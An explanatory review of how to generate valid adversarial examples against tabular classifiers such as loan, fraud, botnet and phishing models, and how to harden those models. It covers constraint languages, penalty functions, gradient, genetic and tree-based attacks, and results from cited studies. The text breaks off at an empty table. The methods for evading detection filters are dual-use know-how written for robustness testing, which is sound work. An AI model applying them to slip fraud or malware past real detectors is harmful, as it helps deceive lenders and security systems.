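# Search-based generation of valid adversarial examples and their use in hardening models

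## What a valid adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Security researchers call making one an evasion attack, because the usual motive is to get something past a filter, such as a spam message or a fraudulent payment. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks.

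Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns images. But banks and network operators run their models on tables of records, where an altered input has to obey rules that don't apply to images. Testers produce adversarial examples to measure how easily a model fails and then to train it on the failures. One way to produce them is search-based generation, in which a program creates many altered versions of an input, scores each one and keeps the best.

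### The model and its table

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application, a network connection or a web address, and each column holds one feature. A classifier takes the row as a list of numbers x and outputs a probability h(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default. The decision H(x) is class 1, "reject", if h(x) is at least a threshold t, and class 0 otherwise. If t is 0.5, the lender rejects an applicant who scores 0.62, and any change that lowers the score to 0.49 reverses the decision. An attacker who does not know t can still push the score as low as possible. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's goal this way.

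Neural networks and random forests recur in this research. A neural network passes the feature values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, so one can calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in any feature. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a chain of tests such as "is income above 3,000?". Its score stays constant while a feature moves between two cut-offs and jumps when the feature crosses one.

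Tree-based models remain hard to beat on tabular data. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five neural architectures with XGBoost, a method that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost separated the two classes best on four of the five datasets, though by small margins. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes such trees as a common choice for fraud detection in production.

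### Why a small change can break a record

Making every pixel in a picture of a cat a shade lighter doesn't change what the picture shows. Designers of image attacks therefore limit the distance between the original and the altered picture, and assume that anything within the limit is a real picture with the same meaning.

A loan record gives no such assurance. Suppose an applicant borrows 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The monthly instalment follows from the other three numbers:

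instalment = L · r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

where L is the amount, r the monthly rate and T the number of months. Here it comes to 332.14. An attack that lowers the instalment to 320 and leaves the other fields alone has changed one number by less than 4%, and the result is a loan that cannot exist.

An attack can just as easily produce an invalid category. Software often stores a card type in several columns, one per type, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can return a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, an example Zeng and colleagues give. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, check for three such faults: a value other than 0 or 1, two active columns in one category, and no active column at all. A monitoring system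 that runs such checks can reject the record before the model processes it, so the attack fails even if the record would have fooled the model.

Distance is also a poor measure of how much a change alters the meaning of a table row. Under one-hot encoding, any change of category alters two columns, so a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" covers the same distance as a switch between two brands of card. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, points out that the first switch may justify a different loan decision. If it does, the model is not wrong to change its output.

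*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) goes further and argues that the main limit on an attack should be what it costs the attacker, with similarity secondary or even irrelevant. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, argue for keeping some limit on distance, since bank staff review doubtful cases by hand and may notice an odd record. They concede that nobody had compared the proposed measures with human judgement, and use Euclidean distance because it is the most established.

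### The definition

The starting example, x₀, is a real input that the model classifies correctly, and x is the altered version. The domain constraints, Ω, are the rules that every real input obeys. Each rule limits a feature to a range or a fixed set of values, or links several features by a formula. The altered input x is a valid adversarial example if four conditions hold.

1. The decision changes: H(x) ≠ H(x₀).
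2. The change is small: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The bars denote a distance, usually the L2 or Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), and ε is the perturbation budget.
3. x satisfies every constraint in Ω.
4. xᵢ = (x₀)ᵢ for every immutable feature i, meaning every feature that the attacker cannot change.

Formulations differ slightly. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) attacked a bank's overdraft model. They set no fixed budget and looked for the closest x that meets the other three conditions. Other authors include the fourth condition in Ω. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) tests validity differently, requiring that immutable features stay unchanged and that x be sufficiently probable given the distribution of real data in its class.

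The fourth condition can rule out an attack entirely. A patient cannot change their blood type, and a customer cannot change their past transactions. A borrower may influence the stated income and the loan's purpose, amount and term, but has no access to the credit bureau's files. In the public loan records of Lending Club, a US lending company, Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 of 47 features as immutable because the lender controls them.

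Whether an adversarial example counts as valid depends on the list of constraints it is checked against. If no constraint rules out a 19-year-old with twenty years of credit history, such a record can pass every check.

### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard description of that gap between passing the checks and being real. It distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real objects (loans, files, texts), from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the model processes. A feature mapping φ converts an object z into its list of numbers x, so φ(z) = x.

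Going back from x to z is the hard part. For example, a phishing detector might reduce a web address to its length, its number of slashes and a few dozen similar counts. Many addresses share the same counts, and some combinations of counts match no address, since an address can't have more slashes than characters. An attacker who works only with the counts may find a combination that changes the detector's decision but matches no address they could submit.

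The alternative is to alter the object itself and recompute its features. This guarantees that an object with those features exists, but a single edit can shift several features, including some the attacker did not want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They also set four requirements: the attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must keep the function that matters, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning done before the model runs.

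An altered input is realisable if it corresponds to an object that could exist. Realisability is stricter than validity, and the two coincide only when Ω captures every rule of the domain. Applicants face a further obstacle in credit scoring because the lender computes some features internally. They may not know that these features exist or how they depend on the fields in the form.

### What the attacker knows

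In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST classifies black-box attacks by the output the attacker receives. A score-based attack receives the probability, so the attacker can see that a change lowered the risk from 0.62 to 0.58 and continue in that direction. A decision-based attack receives only the final class, which in this example is "reject" both before and after the change, so the attacker has to rely on the few points where the class changes. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) develops a decision-based attack for structured data.

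An attacker who can see a model's scores can also train a copy of the model and attack the copy. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this to large models pretrained for use on many different tables. It trains a small neural network to reproduce the target's probabilities, runs a white-box attack on that network, and tries the resulting inputs on the original. One of its controls measures how often the copy and the original agree on unaltered inputs, and another tests whether the attack does better than random noise of the same size.

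Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, but authors define the term differently. Ghamizi and colleagues call their method grey-box because it requires knowledge of which features the model takes as input but not of the model's internal parameters. Constraint-aware attacks generally also assume knowledge of the domain constraints, which is separate from knowledge of the model.

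White-box tests represent a worst case, and anyone testing their own model already has the necessary access. These tests are less informative about ordinary attackers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

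### Gradient attacks and genetic algorithms

A gradient attack uses the slope of the model's error. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, and its gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇loss(xₖ)))

Each step of projected gradient descent moves every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π brings the result back within the perturbation budget if it falls outside. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step. Both methods require a model with usable gradients. A random forest has none because its score is flat almost everywhere, so an attacker must use another method or train a neural network to imitate the forest. The formula also does not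 include Ω.

A genetic algorithm needs only the model's scores. It starts with a population, say forty versions of one loan application, and gives each a fitness, which is better when the default score is lower, the version is closer to the original, and it violates the rules less. Selection keeps the fitter versions, for example by drawing two at random and discarding the worse. Crossover combines two survivors into a new version, perhaps with the loan amount of one and the term of the other. Mutation then changes a few mutable features at random, which can introduce values that neither parent had. These steps repeat for a set number of generations. The method works on both forests and neural networks, and the fitness can include the rules directly, but it takes many queries. The evolutionary attack in *TabularBench* creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000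 evaluations per starting example, while the gradient attack in the same benchmark takes ten steps.

### Measuring an attack

If a lender should reject 100 applications and its model rejects 80 of them, the model's clean accuracy on these applications is 80%. The attack starts from those 80, since the model already gets the other 20 wrong. It changes the model's decision for 60 of them, but only 24 of the 60 altered applications satisfy the constraints.

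| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross success rate (ignores validity) | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Success rate (valid results only) | 24 / 80 | 30% |
| Robust accuracy on the starting examples | 56 / 80 | 70% |
| Robust accuracy on all 100 applications | 56 / 100 | 56% |

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The 56 applications counted as correct include 36 for which the attack returned an impossible record. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues also count an invalid result as a failed attack, and so as a correct classification. The success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only when the count leaves out inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues state this condition in their review, and it matters when comparing figures across papers.

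Testers often attack only inputs from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loan applications or phishing addresses, because overall accuracy can be high even when a model misses every case of a rare class. If fewer than 1% of transactions are fraudulent, for example, a model that approves all of them is more than 99% accurate.

All these figures depend on the attack used, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club data twice, using the same gradient method and budget. First they ignored the rules during the attack and filtered the results afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the prediction. Then they recomputed the instalment and held the immutable features fixed at every step, which raised the average to 2,832.3. The model was equally vulnerable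 both times, but a tester who only filtered would have missed nearly all of that vulnerability.

### Two kinds of hardening

Hardening a model means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two procedures that other authors often treat as one. One is adversarial retraining, in which the developer attacks the finished model once, adds the resulting examples to the training data and fits the model again. This suits forests and neural networks equally.

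Adversarial training generates fresh examples continuously while the model is still learning. In its best-known form it solves a nested problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Given the correct label y, the inner part finds the permitted change δ that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that damage. Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that this takes eight to ten times as much computation as normal training for a neural network. Adversarial fine-tuning is a compromise that takes less computation. It trains the model normally first and switches to adversarial examples for the last passes through the data.

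Papers use these terms inconsistently. Ghamizi and colleagues, for example, call retraining in this sense "adversarial training". The distinction affects how far a result generalizes. A retrained model has learned from examples that fooled its predecessor, but retraining also moves the boundary between the classes, so a new attack may find adversarial examples that the first attack did not.

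## Writing down the rules an input must obey

A tester who wants valid adversarial examples has to supply the domain constraints Ω in a form that a program can evaluate. A yes-or-no check gives the search little guidance, because it can't distinguish a loan record that violates a rule by one cent from one that violates it by a thousand euros. If the program measures the size of the violation, the search can keep the record that is closer to being valid.

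### Four kinds of constraint

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint. Immutability covers the features the attacker cannot change. Boundaries set a feature's minimum and maximum values. Type determines whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Feature relationships link several features numerically, as the instalment formula does.

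All four kinds of rule occur in the bank overdraft model that Ghamizi and colleagues attacked. A confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing the real features, so they describe stand-ins of similar complexity. A customer's risk level is a whole number from 1 to 10 that only the bank can change, so a type, a boundary and immutability all apply to this feature. The debt ratio must be positive and must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. The transaction must exceed the account balance, or it is not an overdraft. The attacker controls only 16 of the model's 46 features, so the chance of success depends heavily on which customer the attack starts from.

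Constraints on a single feature are easy to enforce. The program skips immutable features, clips out-of-range values and rounds values that should be whole numbers. Constraints between features are harder to enforce because one feature may appear in several of them, and a change that satisfies one constraint can break another.

Fewer published attacks handle relationships than the simpler kinds. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, grouping boundaries and types together as structural constraints. They found that 38 handle these, 33 handle mutability, 28 handle relationships between features, and only 13 handle all three. Some of the 28 rely on generative models instead of explicit rules. These models should in principle learn the relationships by imitating real records. Dyrmishi and colleagues are sceptical of this approach, citing a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99%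 of the records from such generators can violate constraints.

### A language for constraints

For *A Unified Framework*, Simonetto and colleagues designed a small formal language, so that a tester can write the constraints once and use them in different attacks. Its building blocks are numeric expressions, written ψ:

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | (x₀)ᵢ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. An expression can be a constant c, a feature f, two expressions joined by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (⊕), or the value that feature i had in the starting example. Constraints, written ω, combine these expressions:

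ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

The simplest constraints compare two expressions (using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >) or limit a feature to a list of values. For example, "years of credit history ≤ age − 18" excludes a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. "And" (∧) and "or" (∨) join constraints into larger ones.

Referring to the starting example has two uses. Requiring a feature to equal its original value makes it immutable. Requiring it to be at least that value describes an attacker who can only increase it, such as a botnet operator who can open extra network connections but cannot undo those already made.

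"Or" allows if-then rules. For example, "if a web address contains 'http', it contains a slash" becomes "the count of 'http' is 0, or the count of slashes is at least 1". The earlier grammar of Ghamizi and colleagues had no "or" and allowed only one feature on the left side of a comparison.

The language cannot directly express the instalment formula, because (1 + r)^T is a power and the grammar has only the four basic operations. If a lender offers only 36- and 60-month terms, a tester could write out the multiplication for each term and join the two versions with "or", but programming the formula directly is simpler.

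### From constraints to penalties

A penalty function turns each constraint into a number that is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. Simonetto and colleagues give a translation for most constructs in the grammar:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ and ω₂ | penalty of ω₁ + penalty of ω₂ |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |
| ψ is one of ψ₁, …, ψₖ | distance from ψ to the nearest listed value |
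| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny positive number |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | absolute value of ψ₁ − ψ₂ |

"And" becomes a sum because no penalty is negative, so the total is zero only if every part is zero. "Or" becomes a minimum because satisfying one alternative is enough, and the smallest penalty measures the distance to the nearest one. The rules for ≥ and > follow by swapping the two sides. The table has no entry for ≠, but a tester can write it as "less than or greater than". The penalty for the whole record is the sum over all constraints in Ω.

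Two ways of writing the same rule can produce very different penalties. For example, an address might contain "http" once and have no slash. If the rule requires at least one slash, both alternatives are off by 1 and the penalty is 1. If the rule requires more than zero slashes, which means the same thing for a count, the second alternative is off by only τ, so the penalty is almost zero and a program that ignores very small violations would accept the address.

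*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) later used the same translation to attack large models pretrained on many different tables.

### Repairing the instalment

The loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. An attack that lowers the loan to 9,000 and leaves the instalment alone breaks the formula, which now gives 298.93. The penalty is the difference:

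|332.14 − 298.93| = 33.21

The other fields determine the instalment exactly, so recomputing it is quicker than a search that tries different values to reduce this penalty gradually. Setting the instalment to 298.93 brings the penalty to zero in one step. The repair operator in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* does this for every feature that a constraint defines by a formula. If one such feature depends on another, the program must compute them in order. For example, it must compute the instalment before the ratio of instalment to income.

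The tester also has to decide which feature to change when repairing an input. A loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 332.14 would satisfy the formula at an interest rate of about 1.62% a month, but the lender sets the rate, so an applicant cannot change it. If the tester adjusts the instalment instead, the attack changes two features rather than one, which uses more of the perturbation budget, and the new instalment may restore the model's original decision.

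Equality constraints need a small tolerance. The exact instalment on the original loan is 332.1431, so a lender's record that gives 332.14 is off by about a third of a cent and would fail a check for exact equality, even though the loan is real.

Penalties also have to be on a common scale. Suppose a second constraint caps the monthly interest rate at 3% and the altered record has a rate of 3.5%. In raw units this violation is 0.005, while the instalment is off by 33.21. The total is 33.215, and making the interest rate valid would barely reduce it. Dividing each violation by the range of its feature corrects this. If instalments run from 0 to 1,500 and monthly rates from 0 to 0.03, the instalment violation becomes 0.022 and the rate violation becomes 0.167, so the rate now adds more to the total.

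Simonetto and colleagues assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 after scaling. Scale matters even more in their gradient attack, which subtracts the penalties from the model's loss. A penalty of 33 could easily outweigh the loss, and the attack would then optimize only for validity. The instalment formula holds only in the original units, so the program has to convert the scaled values back before evaluating it.

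### Four test sets and their constraints

Simonetto and colleagues wrote constraints for four public data sets, and much of the later research reuses them.

| Data set | Task | Records | Features | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Predict which loans will fail | 1,220,092 | 47 | 10 |
| CTU-13 | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
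| Malware | Detect malicious Windows programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

LCLD comes from the Lending Club loan records. It contains only loans that the company granted, and the label shows whether the borrower repaid. Simonetto and colleagues started with 151 columns and removed those that are often empty and those that a lender could not know at the time of the request, such as later payments. Three of the ten relationships are linear, and the other seven, including the instalment formula, are not. The researchers also set 94 boundaries, at the lowest and highest training values of each of the 47 features. The *TabularBench* version has only 28 features and nine relationships, so results on "LCLD" from different papers may not refer to the same table.

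CTU-13 contains traffic from a university network, and fewer than 1% of its records come from botnets. The features are total packets, bytes and connection times for each of several common ports, and an attacker can change 432 of them. Some of the 360 relationships prevent the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and others follow from how networks operate, such as the maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues counted 326 of the relationships as linear and 34 as non-linear, but in *TabularBench* they call all 360 linear. The difference may be one of notation, since multiplying both sides of "bytes divided by packets is at most 1,500" by the number of packets makes it linear.

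The URL set is half phishing addresses and half legitimate ones. Seven of its relationships are simple inequalities, such as "the host name is no longer than the whole address", and seven are if-then rules like the one about "http" and slashes.

The malware set describes Windows program files by properties extracted without running them. Half the files are malicious. Only 88 of the 24,222 features are immutable. There are only seven relationships, but they involve most of the features. One relationship, for example, compares the number of individual functions a file is recorded as importing with its total import count. More recent studies often add WiDS, a set of intensive-care records with 186 features and about 30 linear relationships.

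### Where constraints come from

Of the reviewed studies that enforce relationships explicitly, 14 take them from people who know the domain and five extract them from data automatically. One of the five also uses manual inspection of the data.

People can write the rules from their own expertise or from documentation. For the malware set, Simonetto and colleagues identified the immutable features from Microsoft's description of the file format. For phishing addresses, the feature definitions are enough, since anyone who knows what "host name length" and "address length" mean can write the inequality between them. *TabularBench* includes a parser that accepts such relationships in a readable notation. But it identified only five public, real-world data sets that had two classes and relationships that could be found or inferred.

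Mining rules from data needs no expert. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes any rule that a real record breaks.

Suppose a network log contains four combinations of service and protocol: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Each candidate rule lists some protocols and some services, and a connection satisfies the rule if its protocol or its service is on the list. There are twelve candidates. Ten of them fail on at least one of the four connections, which leaves two:

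- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

Together these rules exclude SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, the two combinations missing from the log. The algorithm cannot determine whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare.

This becomes a serious problem when rules can contain long lists of values. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that the surviving rules then accept only the training records. In their experiments, they instead allowed only one value per feature in each rule, which gives the attacker as much freedom as possible. This restriction also eliminates many real constraints. With the four connections above, for example, no rule would survive.

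The method still produced 5,330 rules for a network intrusion data set and 1,995 for a phishing data set. Some matched expert knowledge, such as the rule that a rejected TCP connection carries no data. Others described the habits of particular attackers in the data rather than how networks function. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers first reduced the network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

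*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) mines denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For instance, two customers cannot have the same postcode and live in different cities. To check an altered record, the program compares it with real records from the training data. The mining tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the data violates it, so that a few typing errors do not eliminate a useful rule.

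The researchers assessed mined rules by two measures. Completeness is the share of real test records that satisfy all the rules. For soundness, they took records that passed, deliberately broke a constraint known from earlier work, and counted how often the mined rules caught the fault. These are the results on a data set of bank customers:

| Mined rules | Number of checks | Completeness | Soundness |
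|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3,500,000 | 14.4% | 100% |

The large set catches every planted fault but also rejects six out of seven real customers. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the medium set for their attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same system to keep altered records valid on this data set and two others.

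Neither mining method can discover the instalment formula, because Valiant's rules list values and denial constraints compare them, but neither can express addition or multiplication. Similarly, the rules Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from phishing pages captured that an address cannot have more digits than characters but missed subtler dependencies between the proportions of different types of link. For a data set with formulas, mining can supplement a handwritten list of rules but not replace it.

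### Missing, wrong and over-strict rules

Testers can usually find a wrong rule easily by running the constraints on real data before any attack, because every real record should satisfy Ω. For example, if a tester enters an annual interest rate where the instalment formula needs a monthly one, practically every real loan will fail the check.

Over-strict rules can pass this test if the tester uses the same data the rules came from. The boundaries in LCLD fit all the training records by construction, but a new applicant whose income is higher than any in those records would violate them. It is therefore better to test the rules on records that were not used to write them. When Sheatsley and colleagues did this, 1.7% of the network test records and 0.45% of the phishing records broke the learned rules. A rise in this figure over time can also mean that the domain has changed, for example because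 a service has started using another protocol.

Even constraints that researchers treat as ground truth can be too strict. One of the four constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues used to measure soundness requires every student to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but the bank could have a married 40-year-old student as a customer.

During an attack, overly strict rules make the model look safer than it is. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing the learned rules at every step sometimes confined the attack to small regions around the starting example. An attack's success rate also means little unless the rules are listed with it. On the bank data, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack found valid adversarial examples for about 78% of the records with a loose set of rules and about 30% with a stricter, more accurate set.

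Missing rules are harder to detect because they cause no failures on real data. They inflate the success rate, since the attack can use combinations that no real input has. A typical sign is an odd feature shared by many successful examples, such as a credit history longer than the applicant's adult life, because a search keeps any change that lowers the score. Testers can also plant faults, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, and see whether the constraints catch them, but this works only for rules that someone has already thought of. To find the others, a domain expert has to read the altered records or try to build the objects they describe.

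## Trying gradient and tree attacks first

Testers usually run existing attacks before writing their own search. Free software libraries include projected gradient descent (PGD), so a tester only has to prepare the data. PGD is also fast. In their study of hardening, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD took an average of 0.12 seconds per example on botnet data and 0.002 seconds on malware data, where an evolutionary attack took 36 seconds.

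If a standard attack finds even one valid adversarial example, the model has a weakness. Failure is harder to interpret, because an attack may fail even when the model is easy to fool. For instance, the model's gradients can be too flat or misleading for the attack to follow, a problem known as gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues check for this by repeating their image tests with an attack that needs no gradients. With tabular data, attacks more often fail because they ignore the domain constraints.

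### Changing the path through a tree

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, introduced what they believed to be the first attack designed for decision trees. It uses the tree's structure instead of gradients. The attack starts at the leaf (the end point) that the input reaches and searches neighbouring leaves for one with a different class. It then changes the features tested along the way so that the input reaches that leaf instead.

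Suppose a tree tests whether an applicant's monthly income is above 3,000 and, if it is not, whether the instalment is above 325. It rejects an applicant who earns 2,800 and requests the 10,000 loan from the earlier examples, because the instalment is 332.14. The neighbouring leaf approves applicants with a lower instalment, so the attack sets the instalment to 325. The tree then approves the loan, but no loan with these terms has that instalment. The attack does not adjust the loan amount to match, because the tree tests one feature at a time and contains no information about how the features depend on each other.

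Papernot and colleagues did not face this problem because they worked with images of handwritten digits, whose pixels can vary independently. Their attack on a single tree needed changes averaging 1.05%, measured by the sum of absolute changes, compared with 11.5% for their attacks on other types of model.

A random forest is harder to attack because changing the output of one tree may not change the overall decision. Ghamizi and colleagues extended the method by applying it to one tree after another until the forest's decision changes. The bank's forest has 500 trees, so the changes can accumulate.

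### Borrowing gradients from a neural network

The forest has no usable gradients, so Ghamizi and colleagues trained a neural network on the same inputs, using the forest's decisions as labels. They then attacked this surrogate and tested the resulting examples on the forest.

This approach relies on transferability, meaning that an example made to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues measured this on handwritten digits. Their decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which type of model the attack targeted. Their neural network misclassified at most 38.27%. They also trained a simple copy of a model hosted by Amazon, using 800 queries that returned only the predicted class. The hosted model then misclassified 96.19% of the examples made using the copy.

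Ghamizi and colleagues ran two attacks on their surrogate: PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. Instead of working within a fixed budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. The version for Euclidean distance, CW2, minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(0, s₁ − s₂)

where δ is the change, s₁ is the network's score for the correct class and s₂ is its highest score for any other class. The second term is positive while the correct class is ahead and zero once another class has caught up, after which only the distance matters. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack tries several values to find a small change that still fools the network. As with PGD, the formula does not include the domain constraints.

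### No valid example at the bank

Ghamizi and colleagues ran the three attacks on every test request that the forest classified correctly.

| Attack | Gross success rate | Success rate (valid only) | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attack, extended to the forest | 74.86% | 0% | 10.64 |
| PGD on the surrogate | 17.30% | 0% | 0.10 |
| CW2 on the surrogate | 80.00% | 0% | 0.37 |

The gross success rates, which reach four decisions in five, overstate what an attacker could do because they count records that the bank's systems would never receive. The zero rates don't show that the model is safe, since an evolutionary search later found valid adversarial examples for the same forest.

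Ghamizi and colleagues define their problem with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1, so two records with 46 features can be at most √46, or about 6.8, apart. The tree attack's average distance was 10.64, which means either that the attack pushed many values far outside their permitted ranges or that the researchers measured distance on a different scale.

PGD's changes were about a hundred times smaller and still broke the constraints, so staying close to the starting example does not guarantee validity. PGD's low gross success rate may mean that the changes were too small to affect the forest, or that the surrogate was a poor copy of it. The study does not report how often the surrogate and the forest agreed on unaltered requests, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

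### Making the tree attack follow the rules

Ghamizi and colleagues modified the tree attack to take account of the constraints. Their version skips any test on an immutable feature, checks the boundaries of each feature it changes, and then tries to update the other features that depend on that feature.

They ran this version on 4,000 overdraft requests that the forest had correctly rejected. It produced a record that satisfied the constraints for eight requests (0.20%) and a misclassified record for 25.85%, but no record was both valid and misclassified. The earlier gross success rate of 74.86% also included approved requests, so the drop to 25.85% does not measure the effect of the constraints alone.

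Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that attacking the trees one by one limits the attack to a narrow set of changes. Updating the dependent features may also undo its progress. If the attack changes a customer's income to alter one tree's prediction, it must also change the debt ratio, and the new ratio can send the record down a different path in trees it has already attacked.

The tree attack sometimes succeeds. In *A Unified Framework*, Simonetto and colleagues ran the unconstrained version against forests for four public data sets. It found no valid adversarial examples for loans, botnet traffic or malware, but it succeeded for 8.50% of the phishing addresses. For 84.23% of those addresses, the attack's result was valid even without special handling of the constraints. A feature of an address can often change a little without breaking the data set's inequalities and if-then rules, whereas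 almost any change to a single field breaks the instalment formula in the loan data.

### Computing the smallest change exactly

The tree attack stops at the first change that works. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) instead compute the smallest change that alters the decision. They translate all the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions and restricts some variables to whole numbers.

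Each test in a tree, such as "is income below 3,000?", becomes a variable p that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each leaf becomes a variable that is 1 if the input ends there and 0 otherwise. Linear conditions then ensure that the variables describe a possible input:

- An income below 3,000 is also below 4,000, so p₃₀₀₀ ≤ p₄₀₀₀.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1, because an input reaches exactly one leaf.
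- A leaf variable can be 1 only if the answers along the path match.
- The values of the chosen leaves, added over all trees, must fall on the other side of the decision threshold.

A commercial solver called Gurobi then finds the solution closest to the starting example.

A tester can add domain constraints as further conditions. Suppose a category occupies K columns, exactly one of which must contain a 1. If pᵢ is 1 when column i contains a 0, the condition is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. A linear program can only approximate the instalment formula, because the formula multiplies the loan amount by a non-linear function of the interest rate.

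The main advantage of an exact method over the other attacks described here is that it can prove that no adversarial example satisfies the encoded rules. It does so when the solver establishes that the conditions have no solution.

The disadvantage is the running time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input produces a given output from a set of trees is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In practice, the solver handled a model of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. But after the researchers hardened a similar model, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. They also offer a faster approximate attack that changes one feature at a time, always choosing the most effective change. This attack has no built-in way to change two features together, which is necessary when an equation links them.

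Ghamizi and colleagues tried the exact attack on HELOC, a public credit data set with half as many features as the bank's and constraints that link at most two features. After 20 hours, it had found no valid adversarial examples. They describe the method as using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and attribute the failure to the known limitations of such solvers. But Kantchelian and colleagues used a mixed-integer linear program, and a SAT problem appears only in their proof of NP-completeness, so it is unclear which solver Ghamizi and colleagues ran. Because the run was unfinished, its failure is not evidence that the HELOC model has no valid adversarial examples.

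### Repairing the record after the attack

A solver's task is easier if it handles only the constraints, not the model. In *A Unified Framework*, Simonetto and colleagues first ran PGD on a neural network, then used Gurobi to look for a nearby record that satisfied the constraints and stayed within the perturbation budget. Their results table calls this combination "PGD + SAT", although the solver is Gurobi.

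They compared it with plain PGD and with their own attack, C-PGD, which accounts for the constraints at every step. The table shows the share of starting examples for which each attack produced a valid record, a misclassified record, and a record that was both.

| Data set | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
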